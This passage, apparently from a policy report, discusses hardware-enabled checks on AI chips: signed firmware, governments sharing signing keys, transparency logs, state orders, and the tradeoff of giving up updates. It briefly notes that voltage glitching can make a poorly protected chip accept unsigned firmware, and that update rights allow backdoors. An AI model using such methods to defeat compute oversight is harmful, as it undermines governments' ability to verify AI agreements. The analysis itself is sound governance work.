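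*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines ways to build such checks into AI chips. A firmware update could add some of them to existing chips, but this would probably require substantial help from the chips' designers, because the designs are secret and the chips accept only signed firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of transferring the power to approve firmware away from the vendor. If two governments each held one share of the signing key, neither could change the firmware alone.

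Both governments would want to read the code before approving it, and NVIDIA might object to showing it to them. The governments would also have to worry about the chips' owners, who would be under inspection. Someone with physical access to a poorly protected chip can disturb its voltage at the right moment and make it accept unsigned firmware. Neither government could easily rule out that a circuit had been altered.

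### Orders against the design itself

A state that dislikes one of these designs could forbid it. Britain limits changes during a review, so a vendor that wanted to delete its chips' secrets would be safer doing so before a notice arrived. A vendor might also withdraw the product from that country, as Apple did with a feature in Britain.

Designs that are already in customers' chips are harder to undo. If a chip's permanent code runs only firmware recorded in a log, the vendor cannot quietly exempt one customer, because any firmware that removed the check would also have to be in the log. The state could still order the vendor to leave the check out of its next chip.

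Permanent restrictions also limit the vendor's ability to repair mistakes. Dauterman, Fang and colleagues (2022) warn in *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* that developers who can update their software can insert backdoors that are very hard to detect, even with mixed hardware and a public log. They suggest that developers of highly sensitive applications consider giving up the ability to update them. A chipmaker that gave up the ability to update its firmware could not obey an order to change it, but it also could not fix another vulnerability like EntrySign.
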